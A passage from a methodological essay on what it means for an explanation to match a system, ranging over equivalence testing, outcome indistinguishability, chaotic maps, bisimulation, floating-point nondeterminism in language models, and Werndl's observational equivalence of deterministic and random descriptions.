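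Axtell and colleagues saw that this gives researchers an incentive to use small samples, because they are more likely to "establish" equivalence with less data. In a note, they suggested reversing the usual null hypothesis and asking whether the data rule out a difference larger than some chosen amount.

Statisticians call this equivalence testing. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter for the purpose at hand, which serves as the tolerance of the validity criterion. The null hypothesis is now that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, and the researcher claims equivalence only after rejecting this hypothesis. For two averages, a common method is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check that the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the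 5% level, one in each direction.

The averages were 20.0 and 21.3 regions, but individual runs varied a lot, with standard deviations of 10.1 and 12.6. With ten runs of each model, the 90% interval for the difference is roughly −8 to +10 regions, which is far too wide to show that the averages are equivalent to within, say, two regions, or 10% of the average. Even if the true averages were identical, the researchers would need more than 500 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within that margin.

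This calculation covers only averages, and two models can have the same average but different distributions. To compare whole distributions, the researcher has to set a margin for the distance between them. Axtell and colleagues expected that such a test would have no simple formula and that researchers would have to estimate the uncertainty by resampling their data.

### Outcomes that nobody can pair

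No run of Axelrod's model corresponds to a particular run of Sugarscape, so nobody can compare the two models run by run. In medicine, each patient does have two outcomes to compare, one with the drug and one without it, but nobody can observe both because the patient either takes the drug or doesn't.

*A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions* (De Lara, 2023) distinguishes three ways in which two causal models of a treatment can agree. The strictest is "almost-sure" equivalence, where the models give each individual the same outcome under each treatment, except in cases with probability zero. Under "cross-outcome" equivalence, the models need only give the same joint distribution of outcomes with and without treatment. "Single-outcome" equivalence requires only the same distribution of outcomes for each treatment taken separately. In all three, the models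 also have to fit the data on who received which treatment and what those people were like beforehand.

De Lara considers the almost-sure level inessential in practice because researchers never see the random variables, only values drawn from their "laws", or probability distributions. In the coin example, we could see that the system and the explanation never agreed because we knew which outputs belonged to the same toss. If we had only a separate list of outputs from each, no statistical test could show that they never agreed.

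Cross-outcome equivalence can be just as hard to test. In a simplified version of one of De Lara's examples, untreated patients' health scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and treated patients' scores follow the same curve centred on 1. One explanation is that the drug adds 1 to everyone's score. Another is that a patient who would score u without the drug scores 1 − u with it. Both explanations predict the right distribution for each group, so a randomised trial that records one score per patient could not distinguish between them, however large it was. The average benefit is 1 under both explanations, but under the second the drug harms everyone whose untreated score is above 0.5, which is 31% of patients.

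A health service that cares only about the total benefit can ignore the difference, but a doctor who has to warn patients about possible harm can't. She needs other evidence, such as a trial that gives each patient the drug in one period and not in another. Such a trial helps only if the patient's condition would have been the same in both periods without the drug.

### Which tests do the two have to pass?

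The docking study compared the models only on the number of regions in each run. If the researchers had also recorded the sizes of the regions or how many steps each run took, they might have found differences. Whether two distributions count as indistinguishable depends on the tests we allow.

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) built this into a definition. The paper deals with programs that assign probabilities to individuals, such as a cancer patient's chance of surviving for five years. We can't repeat one patient's five years to see how often the patient survives. When a program uses very detailed records, there may be no second patient with the same record, so nobody can check the probability against a frequency among similar patients.

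Their solution is to compare real outcomes with outcomes simulated from the program's predictions. Draw a patient i at random, and let p(i) be the program's predicted chance of survival. The real outcome is what happened to the patient. To get a simulated outcome, toss a biased coin that comes up "survived" with probability p(i). A "distinguisher" A is a procedure that examines the patient's record and one of these outcomes, then returns 1 or 0. The program is outcome indistinguishable for a given class of distinguishers if, for every A in that class,

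|Pr[A(i, real outcome) = 1] − Pr[A(i, simulated outcome) = 1]| ≤ ε.

Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no practical test can tell them apart beforehand. A program that gives everyone a 50% chance then passes every practical test, even though its probability is wrong for every patient. If someone develops a blood test that separates the two groups, a new distinguisher can return 1 when the outcome agrees with the blood test, which happens in 100% of real cases and 50% of simulated ones. The program now fails, although neither it nor the patients have changed.

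If we allow every distinguisher, including those no computer could run in practice, the program can pass only if p(i) differs from the true probability by at most ε on average over patients. This is an approximate version of the conditional agreement described earlier, which requires the explanation and the system to give the same probabilities for each input. Distributional agreement therefore ranges from matching one overall frequency to matching the probabilities for nearly every individual.

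Dwork and colleagues also vary how much the distinguishers can learn about the program. They imagine a medical board that audits it with one of four levels of access. At the first level, the board sees only patients' records and outcomes. At the second, it also sees the program's prediction for each of those patients. At the third, it can get the program's prediction for any patient, real or invented, and at the fourth, it can read the code.

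A program can pass at the first level and fail at the second. Suppose that half of a group of patients survive, with no pattern that anyone can find, but the program gives some of them a 90% chance of survival and an equal number a 10% chance. The average prediction is 50%, which is correct. A board that can't tell who received which prediction may notice nothing wrong. Once it sees the predictions, it can check the patients given a 90% chance and find that only half survived. Dwork and colleagues show that passing at the second level is essentially the same as "multi-calibration", which requires predictions to pass this kind of check within every subgroup on a chosen list.

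Programs that pass at the first two levels need not be very complex, because their size grows in proportion to the size of the distinguishers and to 1/ε². Under plausible assumptions about computational difficulty, Dwork and colleagues prove that no comparable guarantee is possible at the upper two levels, where some programs that pass have to be far more complex than the distinguishers that test them. They take this as support for the demand that auditors of the risk scores used in United States courts be able to test the program on their own cases, because a record of its past predictions allows only a weaker test.

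### Averages that describe nobody

The program that gives every patient a 50% chance is right about the group but wrong about every patient in it. Railton describes the same possibility for uranium. Suppose hidden differences in structure divided the atoms into two types, 23% of one and 77% of the other, with different probabilities of decay. A law that gave every atom the same probability could accurately predict the decay rate of a large sample, but it would be false of every atom in it. Railton concludes that an explanation based on this law would be false, even before anyone discovered the two types.

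Averaging can hide differences between individuals, just as it can hide errors that cancel out in a score. Psychologists ran into this problem when they studied learning. If we train a group of animals and plot the share that respond correctly on each trial, we often get a smooth curve that rises quickly and then levels off. The psychologist William Estes warned in a 1956 article on group data that we can't infer from such a curve that each animal learns gradually, because infinitely many different sets of individual curves could produce the same average.

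Suppose each animal learns gradually. Its chance of responding correctly starts at 0, and each training trial closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1. After n trials, the chance is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Now suppose instead that each animal learns all at once, with a 1 in 10 chance of learning on each trial. It never responds correctly before it learns and always does afterwards. The expected share of animals that have learned after n trials is also 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Both explanations predict that 10% of the animals will respond correctly after one trial, 41% after five, 65% after ten and 88% after twenty.

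The two explanations match in distribution at every point on the curve. But if each animal learns suddenly, no animal ever has a 65% chance of responding correctly. To see the difference, we have to follow the same animals from one trial to the next. If learning is gradual and the responses are otherwise independent, about 20% of the animals will respond correctly after ten trials and then fail after the eleventh, whereas none will if learning is sudden.

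In 2004, the psychologists Charles Gallistel, Stephen Fairhurst and Peter Balsam examined the records of individual animals from several standard learning experiments with pigeons, rabbits, rats and mice. They concluded that the smooth group learning curve was a product of averaging. Individual animals typically went from the untrained to the trained level abruptly, often in close to a single step, but at different times. The smooth group curve is therefore no evidence that each animal's behaviour changes gradually. The finding doesn't rule out a gradual change inside the animal that affects its behaviour only once it passes some threshold.

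Gallistel and his colleagues recommended measuring how long each animal takes to start responding. An explanation of sudden learning can match the distribution of these times without predicting when any particular animal will learn. In the example, it only has to predict that about half the animals learn by the seventh trial and that about one in eight are still untrained after the twentieth. The explanation still has to match a distribution, but of a quantity measured in each animal instead of an average over all of them. A trainer who only wants to know how many trials it takes for 88% of the animals to respond can use the group curve, because the answer is twenty whichever way they learn.

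## When must an explanation match a system over time?

As the learning curves showed, some differences between explanations appear only when we follow the same individuals over time. An explanation has to match a system over time whenever the question is about order or timing, such as whether patients relapse after they recover. It doesn't have to reproduce the whole sequence, because for some systems even the correct explanation can't.

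### Three explanations of a chaotic system

The logistic map is a rule that turns a number x between 0 and 1 into a new number, x′ = 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.538, 0.994, 0.022, 0.088 and 0.321. Biologists use rules of this kind as simple models of a population that grows while small and crashes when too large. Nothing in the rule is random, so the starting value fixes the whole sequence. Suppose this rule is the target system, and someone who has recorded 1,000 steps is considering three explanations.

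One explanation is the true rule with a starting value that is wrong by 10⁻¹⁰. Each step multiplies a small gap between two values by about |4 − 8x|, which is close to 4 near the ends of the range and close to 0 in the middle. The Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which such gaps grow, and a positive exponent is the usual sign of chaos. Anteneodo's *Statistics of finite-time Lyapunov exponents in the Ulam map* gives this map's exponent as ln 2, so a gap doubles at each step on average. After 33 doublings, a gap of 10⁻¹⁰ would be 0.86, so the explanation stops matching the path after about 33 steps. *Logistic Map*, a paper on using the map to generate random numbers, similarly reports that a gap of 10⁻¹² grows to about 0.1 by around step 40. Measuring the starting value ten times more accurately adds only three or four steps.

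The same explanation still gets the long-run statistics right. From almost any starting value, the map's values have the density 1/(π√(x(1 − x))), which is highest near 0 and 1. About 20% of the values are below 0.1, another 20% are above 0.9, and only 6% are between 0.45 and 0.55. (There are exceptions, such as 0.75, which the rule turns into 0.75 again.)

Another explanation is that each value is an independent random draw from this density. This matches the system's histogram and its autocorrelation, the correlation between each value and the value some number of steps later. Anteneodo notes that the system's autocorrelation is zero at every lag, even though each value completely determines the next. The rule gives x and 1 − x the same successor, so high and low values lead to the same results on average, and correlation detects only straight-line relationships. The next value is exactly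 1 − 4(x − ½)², so plotting each value against its successor would show a parabola.

The error also shows up in pairs of consecutive values. A third of the map's values are above 0.75, but two in a row never are, because the rule turns every number above 0.75 into one below 0.75. With independent draws, one pair in nine would have both values above 0.75. The commuter's employer would care about this kind of difference.

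Totals over many steps are a weaker test. *The Emergence of the Normal Distribution in Deterministic Chaotic Maps* (Zanette and Samengo, 2024) compares sums of successive values with sums of independent draws. For the logistic map, both kinds of sum have the same variance and approach the same bell curve as the number of terms grows, though the map's sums approach it more slowly. Long totals alone would therefore show almost no difference. For a related map, which doubles a number and drops the whole-number part, the difference persists as the sums get longer. Its long sums have three times the variance that independent draws would give, so an explanation based on such draws would understate how much long totals vary.

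The last explanation is a table of the recorded run. It matches all 1,000 steps exactly, but it doesn't predict step 1,001 or a run with a different starting value.

| Explanation | Path of the recorded run | Long-run histogram | Pairs of successive values | After the recording ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule, start off by 10⁻¹⁰ | Lost after about 33 steps | Right | Right | Right statistics, wrong path |
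| Independent draws | Never matched | Right | Wrong | Right histogram, wrong order |
| Table of the run | Exact | As recorded | As recorded | No prediction |

A test of the path over all 1,000 steps would rank these explanations badly, with the table first and the true rule below a constant forecast of 0.5. Once the true rule's predictions have diverged from the actual path, their mean squared error is about 0.25, the same as for independent draws. The constant forecast would have an error of only 0.125, because it never predicts a peak at the wrong time.

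It makes more sense to compare paths only for as long as the accuracy of the starting value allows, and to compare statistics after that. The statistics should include pairs or longer runs of values, since a histogram can't distinguish the map from random draws. (Some random descriptions can pass those tests too, which is a separate problem.)

### One step at a time or running free

There are two ways to test an explanation that predicts what a system does next. In a one-step test, the tester gives it the system's actual state at every step, and it predicts only the next state. In free running, it gets only the starting state and then takes its own predictions as input. A one-step test is easier to pass because the explanation starts each prediction from the actual state, so its earlier errors don't carry over.

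Suppose someone estimates the logistic map's multiplier as 3.83 instead of 4. The estimated map's one-step predictions are off by about 0.02 on average and never by more than 0.043. But when it is run repeatedly on its own output, it eventually settles into a cycle of three values, roughly 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957, while the real map keeps wandering over the whole range. Independent draws from the real map's long-run distribution match its histogram perfectly but are useless as one-step predictions. Accurate one-step predictions therefore don't guarantee the right long-run behavior, or vice versa.

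Researchers who train neural networks to imitate chaotic systems face both problems. In *Using Machine Learning to Replicate Chaotic Attractors and Calculate Lyapunov Exponents*, Pathak, Lu and colleagues (2017) used a "reservoir", a network whose internal connections stay fixed while linear regression sets the weights that produce its output. After training it on measurements of a system, they let it run on its own outputs. If its long-run behaviour was right, they said the network reproduced the system's "climate". They could then use the network to estimate the system's Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast errors grow. A network can thus get these rates right even if it can't follow the system's path for long. For the Lorenz system, a standard set of three chaotic equations, they found that getting the climate right could require tuning the network.

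*Attractor Reconstruction by Machine Learning* (2018) partly explains why some networks keep the right climate and others lose it. A chaotic system's states stay close to a limited set, called the attractor. Some of a trained network's small errors push it away from the states in its training data. If the network's own dynamics bring it back, it keeps moving around the attractor, although on a different path from the system's. If they push it further away, it ends up in states that its training did not cover. The paper measures this with an additional Lyapunov exponent for gaps that lead off the attractor, and shows that the exponent corresponds to the successes and failures in its examples.

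Recent work treats short-term accuracy and matching long-run statistics as separate goals. *Conditional Quantum Priors for Chaotic Fluid Dynamics* (2026) warns that accurate short-term predictions may not preserve long-run statistics, and it trains a predictor on both. *Data-Adaptive Learning of Dynamical Systems by Matching Transfer Operators and Invariant Measures* (2026) argues that requiring a model to stay close to a reference path at every step can be unnecessarily strict. It instead divides the possible states into cells and compares how much time the model and the system spend in each.

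*Physics is the Best Teacher* (2026) gives an example of such a test. Its unit is the Lyapunov time, in which a small gap between two paths grows by a factor of about 2.7. The researchers ran each model from 500 starting states for 50 Lyapunov times, discarded the first five, and compared the remaining 450,000 states with the same number from a highly accurate solution of the equations. They also compared transitions between states, which comparing the two sets of states alone would miss. According to the paper, no prediction stays aligned with the true path for more than "a few Lyapunov times". That is about right for a model with a starting error of 1%, which reaches full size after 4.6 Lyapunov times. The logistic map explanation lasted for 23 only because its starting error was so small.

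Even a good model can do better on one score than on another. *Watch your neighbors* (2026) compares its own training method with DySLIM, which directly rewards matching long-run statistics. The two were close on short forecasts. DySLIM was slightly better on long-run statistics, while the new method was better at reproducing how nearby states move relative to each other. *Position* (2026), which urges people who forecast time series to learn from the study of dynamical systems, found much larger differences when it tested models on free runs of 10,000 steps. Models designed to reconstruct a system's dynamics did clearly better on long-run properties than ordinary forecasting models. In one comparison, the ordinary forecasting models all settled into a fixed value or a repeating cycle, as the rule with the multiplier 3.83 does.

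### Small errors over many steps

Even in a system that isn't chaotic, one mistake can lead an explanation into situations where it makes more. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied this in programs that learn to copy an expert, such as a human driver. Let ε be the probability that the program chooses differently from the expert at a given step, measured in situations the expert gets into. If the penalty at each step is at most 1, then over T steps the program's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

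The bound grows with T² because the effects of a mistake can last. The probability that the program has left the expert's path by step t is at most tε, and every step after that may have the maximum cost of 1. Adding tε over all T steps gives about T²ε/2, which is within the bound. If the program could always return to the path immediately, the extra cost would be at most Tε.

The same bound applies to an explanation if we treat the system as the expert and count the steps on which the two disagree. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the bound allows up to 25 steps of disagreement in a run of 500, compared with an average of 0.05 if mistakes had no lasting effect. With an error rate of 1 in 100, it allows 2,500, which exceeds the length of the run and so guarantees nothing. These are worst-case figures. For example, an explanation of a thermostat can get one reading wrong and soon be right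 again, because the room returns to the same temperature anyway.

An explanation that agrees with a system at almost every step may still fail to match whole sequences. Suppose an explanation of a language model names the right next token 99% of the time, given the text so far. If its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 500 tokens of a text right is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. To get 90% of such texts entirely right, it would need to be right on about 99.98% of tokens. But the errors may not be independent. If they all fell in one text out of every hundred, 99% of the texts would match perfectly, whereas if every text had exactly five errors, none would. The rate per step is the same in all these cases, so anyone who cares about whole sequences has to count matching sequences directly.

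Psychologists face the same issue when they fit models to people's choices. They usually use a one-step test, which measures how probable each choice was under the model, given the earlier choices and rewards. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two buttons, and after some practice 95% of her presses are on the button that pays out more often. A model that predicts she will always repeat her last choice is right about 90% of the time. But if the model is run on its own choices instead of hers, it repeats its first press forever, and half the time that is the worse button. The model did well on the one-step test because its input included her earlier choices, which reflected what she had learned.

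Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017), in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, argue that researchers should therefore also simulate each model and check whether it produces the behaviour they want to explain. They should reject a model that doesn't, even if it fits the individual choices better than its rivals. Since people and models both choose partly at random, nobody expects the simulated choices to match a person's one by one. Researchers instead compare patterns, such as how quickly the share of good choices rises.

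### When the same sequences are not enough

Two systems can produce the same sequences and still differ in what they allow at each moment. Suppose two vending machines each take a coin and then serve tea or coffee. After the coin goes into the first machine, both buttons work, so the customer can choose. In the second machine, the coin locks one of the two buttons, and nobody can predict which. If a is inserting the coin, b is getting tea and c is getting coffee, computer scientists write the first machine as a.(b + c) and the second as a.b + a.c, where the dot means "and then" and the plus sign means "or".

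A trace is a sequence of actions that a system can perform. Both machines have the same traces: nothing at all, a alone, a then b, and a then c. This makes them "trace equivalent", so a log of past sales could have come from either. But a customer who wants tea can always get it from the first machine and may not be able to get it from the second.

Bisimulation, a stricter relation developed by the computer scientists David Park and Robin Milner, captures this difference. Two states are bisimilar if, whenever either can perform an action, the other can perform the same action and the states they reach are also bisimilar. Suppose the second machine takes a coin and locks the coffee button. The first machine can match this only by taking a coin, which leaves both its buttons working. The first machine can then serve coffee and the second can't, so the states they have reached are not bisimilar,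 and neither are the machines.

*The Linear Time – Branching Time Spectrum* (van Glabbeek, 1990) arranges more than ten relations by which systems they can distinguish, from trace equivalence, the weakest, to bisimulation, the strictest. Failures equivalence, which lies between them, compares what each system may refuse to do after each trace. It distinguishes the vending machines because only the second can refuse tea after taking a coin.

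Records of single runs can't distinguish every pair of systems, even if they include every refusal. For example, a.(b.c + b.d) and a.b.c + a.b.d both do a, then b, then either c or d, and nobody can control which. The first system settles this at b and the second at a. An experimenter could detect the difference if she could copy the system after a and try b on both copies. With the first system, she would sometimes find c available on one copy and d on the other, which could never happen with the second. Van Glabbeek's ordering therefore also ranks what experimenters can do, much like the four levels of access that Dwork and colleagues gave their medical board.

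These distinctions disappear if a system is deterministic, meaning that its current state and the next action fix the state that follows. For two deterministic systems, having the same traces is enough to make them bisimilar. When a system isn't deterministic, the right relation depends on what people will do with the explanation. An accountant who reads sales logs needs only the traces, but the customer needs to know which buttons will work. How often the second machine refuses tea would matter to her too, but none of these relations considers probabilities. (Kim Larsen and Arne Skou later defined a version of bisimulation that does.)

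### When a system disagrees with itself

A test of whole sequences assumes that the system has a definite sequence to match. A language model may not have one, even under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The same model can produce different texts from the same prompt on different hardware.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a common 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The next number after 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. If we add the two small numbers first, their total is large enough for the result to round up to 1.0078. If we start from 1 and add them one at a time, each is too small to change it, and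 the result is 1. Different chips and settings split up the same long sums in different ways. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the text then follows from a different word. In one of the paper's examples, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

They ran four models in twelve settings, combining two types of graphics chip, two numbers of chips and three batch sizes (how many prompts the hardware processes together). Their most widely repeated result is that one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, varied by up to 9% in accuracy and 9,000 tokens in response length. Both figures are standard deviations across the twelve settings, so the largest differences between settings were bigger. The figures come from AIME'24, a set of only 30 competition mathematics problems,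 so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. A standard deviation of 9.15 points means that the best and worst settings differed by at least six problems.

On MATH500, a larger set of 500 problems, the same model produced more than one text for over 90% of them, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was only about one point. With FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven digits, the texts differed on only 2.2% of problems. Yuan and colleagues recommend either using FP32 or sampling randomly over many runs and reporting averages with error bars. With 64 sampled runs per problem on AIME'24, the model's average accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 0.37 points across settings.

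An explanation that predicts a single text for each of the 500 problems can therefore be right in all twelve settings on fewer than 10% of them. No improvement to the explanation can change that, because on the other problems the model produces different texts in different settings. We can reasonably expect the explanation to predict the model's accuracy to within a point or two, but not to give one text that is correct on every machine.

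How often a system agrees with itself limits how closely we can require an explanation to match it, but the two rates of agreement can differ. Suppose a model writes the same text on two machines for 40% of prompts. An explanation could match both machines on those prompts and one machine on each of the others, for an average agreement of 70%. If a system is random, even a crude explanation can agree with it more often than it agrees with itself. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, two series of tosses agree 82% of the time, while a prediction of heads every time is right 90% of the time. That prediction is still a poor explanation because it leaves out the tails.

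The limit also depends on engineering. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, tested three models on four benchmarks and three types of chip. With the usual BF16 arithmetic, the output text differed between at least two of the chips for 31% to 100% of the problems in a benchmark. The researchers then used 32-bit arithmetic and rewrote the most important calculations so that every chip adds the numbers in the same order. This removed the differences in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, and only one problem still differed in the twelfth. The models whose texts were compared in both studies had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the figures may differ for much larger models.

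Cooper and colleagues also had to make sure that the prompts were the same. One model's standard prompt includes the date, so when a set of runs went past midnight, the changed date produced what looked like a disagreement between chips on up to 37.6% of the problems.

If each token has a chance p of changing and a text has L tokens, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^L estimates how often texts would differ. Like the calculation for 500 tokens at 99%, it assumes that tokens change independently. Across 18 comparisons, the median prediction was 1.5 times the measured rate, so assuming independence gives a useful estimate that tends to be too high.

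One objection is that a model on two different chips is two target systems, each with its own definite text. Anyone who needs an exact match can name the hardware and settings as part of the domain, but the explanation then has to predict how a particular chip rounds its sums, and few people who ask why a model gave an answer want to know that. Another option is to compare next-token probabilities only for as long as the texts are the same. In BF16, moving to another type of chip typically changed the ratio between the probabilities of the two leading tokens by about 6%. If the tolerance were much tighter than that, the explanation would have to match the model more closely than the model's runs on different chips match each other.

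### Do two training runs count as the same?

A neural network also changes during training, and researchers may want to know whether two networks have reached the same stage. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, treats two saved copies of a network as equivalent if they respond alike when their training is disturbed and then continues. The networks were small transformers learning to add numbers modulo 97. For 200 steps, the disturbance tripled weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's weights small.

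Such a definition is useful only if a copy responds in much the same way each time. Truong therefore continued training each copy in three pairs of runs, one with the disturbance and one without. The two runs in a pair used the same training examples, but the examples differed from pair to pair. Truong then measured how much the disturbance changed test error. After 500 steps, 93% of the relevant variation in this response came from differences between copies and 7% from the choice of training examples. The share from differences between copies fell to 59% after 1,000 steps and 53% after 2,000. A copy's response is therefore much less stable over longer runs, which leaves less for an explanation to match.

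Truong next examined fifteen measurements of each copy's weights, internal activity and training state. Within a run, adding them to the copy's error rates and overall weight size improved predictions of whether it would respond more or less strongly than the run's average. He then used the measurements to pair each copy with one from a separately trained network that should respond in the same way. Their responses were 16.1% closer than those of copies paired without the fifteen measurements. But when he shuffled the part of the measurements that error rates and weight size couldn't predict, 30% of the shuffled versions did at least as well, so the improvement isn't evidence that the measurements can identify equivalent copies.

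Truong's explanation is that prediction requires only that some formula can extract the response from the measurements, while matching also requires that copies with similar measurements respond in similar ways. Suppose we describe patients by their height in centimetres and by a blood marker that runs from 0 to 10, and only the marker affects how well a drug works. A formula that ignores height can predict the drug's effect perfectly. But if we pair patients by the overall distance between their measurements, two people of the same height with markers of 1 and 9 are closer than two people with the same marker whose heights differ by 20 centimetres.

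The example also suggests pairing patients by their predicted responses, which would solve the matching problem if an accurate formula worked for every patient. Truong's measurements fell well short of that, accounting for at most 17.5% of the remaining variation in response, and only relative to each run's own average. The result comes from one small network on one task. When Truong planted an artificial signal to check his test, the test reliably detected it only at about eight times the strength he had measured in the real data. A weaker link between the measurements and equivalence could therefore still exist.

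## Can matching behaviour show that an explanation is the right one?

An explanation can match a system's behaviour in every way its purpose requires and still be wrong about how the system works, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the commuter's bus is late on exactly the mornings when it rains. She thinks rain puts more cars on the road. Her neighbour thinks people who usually walk take the bus when it rains, so the driver spends longer at each stop. Both theories predict the same late mornings, but a new bus lane would help only if the commuter is right.

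This is underdetermination again, though here anyone could resolve it by timing the bus at its stops. More testing doesn't help when rival explanations make the same predictions about everything the tests could measure.

### The same answers by a different procedure

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn wanted to know when a computer program explains how a person thinks. In *Computation and cognition* (1980), he treated both people and computers as physical systems whose behaviour follows rules for handling symbols. In his terms, a program is weakly equivalent to a person if it gives the same output for every input, and strongly equivalent if it also uses the same procedure.

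Weak equivalence is pointwise agreement over the whole domain, and it is easy to achieve without strong equivalence. The function XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One program could compute |a − b|, another could compute a + b − 2ab, and a third could look up the answer in a table with four entries. All three are right on all four inputs. A wider domain separates them, since at a = b = 0.5 the formulas give 0 and 0.5, and the table has no entry. But two programs can agree on every pair of numbers and still work differently. One could find |a − b| by subtracting b from a and dropping any minus sign, while the other compares the numbers first and then subtracts the smaller from the larger.

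Other measurements, such as how long an answer takes, may help show which explanation is right. In 1966 the psychologist Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise a few digits and then say whether a given digit was among them. Each extra digit added about 38 milliseconds to the response, whether the answer was yes or no, and he concluded that people check the whole list one digit at a time. James Townsend later showed that a process that checks all the digits at once, but works more slowly when there are more of them, can produce the same times.

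*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that neither timing nor people's own reports can decide between rival programs unless the programs' states correlate with types of brain state. This may be too strict, because if we assume that each step takes about the same time, timing can rule out a program whose number of steps grows much faster than people's response times, although that assumption is itself a claim about internal processes.

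Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes the most extreme case of weak equivalence without strong equivalence. It argues against the view that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types to it. Block imagined programmers listing every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. The list would be enormous but finite, because a person can type only finitely many things in an hour. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

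When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. The judge replies, and the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with all three sentences. It can carry on for an hour, whatever the judge types. Yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

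Block considers the objection that no such machine could exist. He supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences, so there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents were offering a definition of intelligence, and a single conceivable counterexample refutes a definition. To the objection that the programmers have to know the length of the test in advance, he replies that nobody could pass a test that lasted 500 years either.

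These replies work against a definition, but for someone explaining an actual machine, the size of the list is evidence. Block notes that the programmers could save space by storing only one reply to each thing the judge might say. With 50 turns for the judge, that still makes about (10¹⁵)⁵⁰, or 10⁷⁵⁰, conversations. A machine that fits in a room and sustains an hour of sensible conversation on any subject can't be working from a complete list of them, so it must produce at least some of its replies in another way.

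This inference uses a fact about the machine's size as well as its behaviour. Block makes a similar point about an amended definition that requires a system to give sensible replies without its search growing explosively. He says that anyone who adds that condition has already accepted that the inner processing matters.

### Random or deterministic?

We can often explain the same observations with either a deterministic rule or chance. For example, independent random draws failed to match the logistic map's pairs of successive values. But if an observer records only whether each value is above 0.75, a better random rule does match the map. Under this rule, the next value is always below 0.75 after one above it, and a fair coin decides whether the next value is above or below 0.75 after one below it. If we draw the map's starting value from its long-run density, the map and this rule give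 every sequence of records exactly the same probability.

Werndl (2009), in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*, showed how general this is. She counts a deterministic system and a random process as observationally equivalent if they have the same possible observed values and give the same probabilities to sequences of those values. This is the weaker form of trajectory-level agreement. It requires a probability distribution over the deterministic system's states. The observation must also give the same value for some different states, because an observer who saw the exact state would always see the same state follow it.

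In one of Werndl's examples, the baker's system, the apparent chance comes entirely from a point's starting position in a square. Each step moves the point by stretching the square to twice its width and half its height, cutting it in two and putting the right half on top of the left. The observer sees only whether the point is in the left or right half of the square. If we write the point's horizontal position in binary, the first digit gives the half, and each step deletes that digit and moves the next one into its place. If the point starts at 0.3, for instance, the observer sees left, right, left, left, right, right. The binary digits of a randomly chosen starting position behave like tosses of a fair coin, so the sequence the observer sees does too.

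Werndl proves that if a system meets three conditions, chance of this kind appears under every observation that distinguishes a finite number of values (at least two). This means that at least one observed value does not determine the next. First, the probability that the system is in any given region of states must not change over time. Second, the system must be ergodic, which means roughly that its states do not divide into separate parts that it never moves between. Third, no region with a probability strictly between 0 and 1 may return exactly to itself after any fixed number of steps.

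A clock hand that jumps between twelve positions fails the last condition, because every set of positions returns to itself after twelve jumps, and someone reading the dial sees no randomness. A system can meet the conditions without being chaotic. For example, a point that moves round a circle by the same irrational fraction of a turn at each step meets them, even though nearby points stay close together forever. Many systems in mechanics are not ergodic as a whole, but the result may still apply within some region of their states.

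More precise instruments can rule out independent draws, but they may not reveal the deterministic rule. Werndl proves that, under mild assumptions that she says hold for the deterministic systems scientists use, there is some level of precision at which no process of independent draws fits. But for one class of systems, which includes the logistic map and some models of billiards, a Markov process, in which the probabilities for the next outcome depend only on the present one, fits at every level of precision ε. This means that we can pair the system's paths with those of the process so that, at each moment, the state and the outcome are less than ε apart, except for a set of states with probability below ε. *On the observational equivalence of continuous-time deterministic and indeterministic descriptions* (Werndl 2011) gives similar results for systems that change continuously.

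Conversely, every random process has a deterministic equivalent. In one such equivalent, the system's state is the entire sequence of outcomes, past and future. The rule moves one place along the sequence at each step, and the observer sees only the current entry. Werndl calls this "a cheat" because the states already contain the answers, as Block's list does. Some random processes, such as coin tossing, also have deterministic equivalents that scientists use for other purposes. In 2009, Werndl knew of no proof that every random process has a deterministic equivalent that avoids this cheat.

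Werndl's result also leaves open whether to prefer the deterministic or the random description. The philosopher Patrick Suppes thought they were equally good. John Winnie preferred the deterministic one, because a more precise instrument may force us to replace any particular random process, while the deterministic system can stay the same. Werndl rejects both views. If the phenomenon is really random, she says, the random description is better even if the randomness is too small to detect. If we don't know, the choice depends on other knowledge, such as theories of fundamental physics. In *On choosing between deterministic and indeterministic models*, Werndl later argued that indirect evidence can favour one of the models. For example, the success of Newtonian models of similar systems supports a Newtonian model of a new system, even if a random model fits the new data equally well.

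### Several circuits for one network

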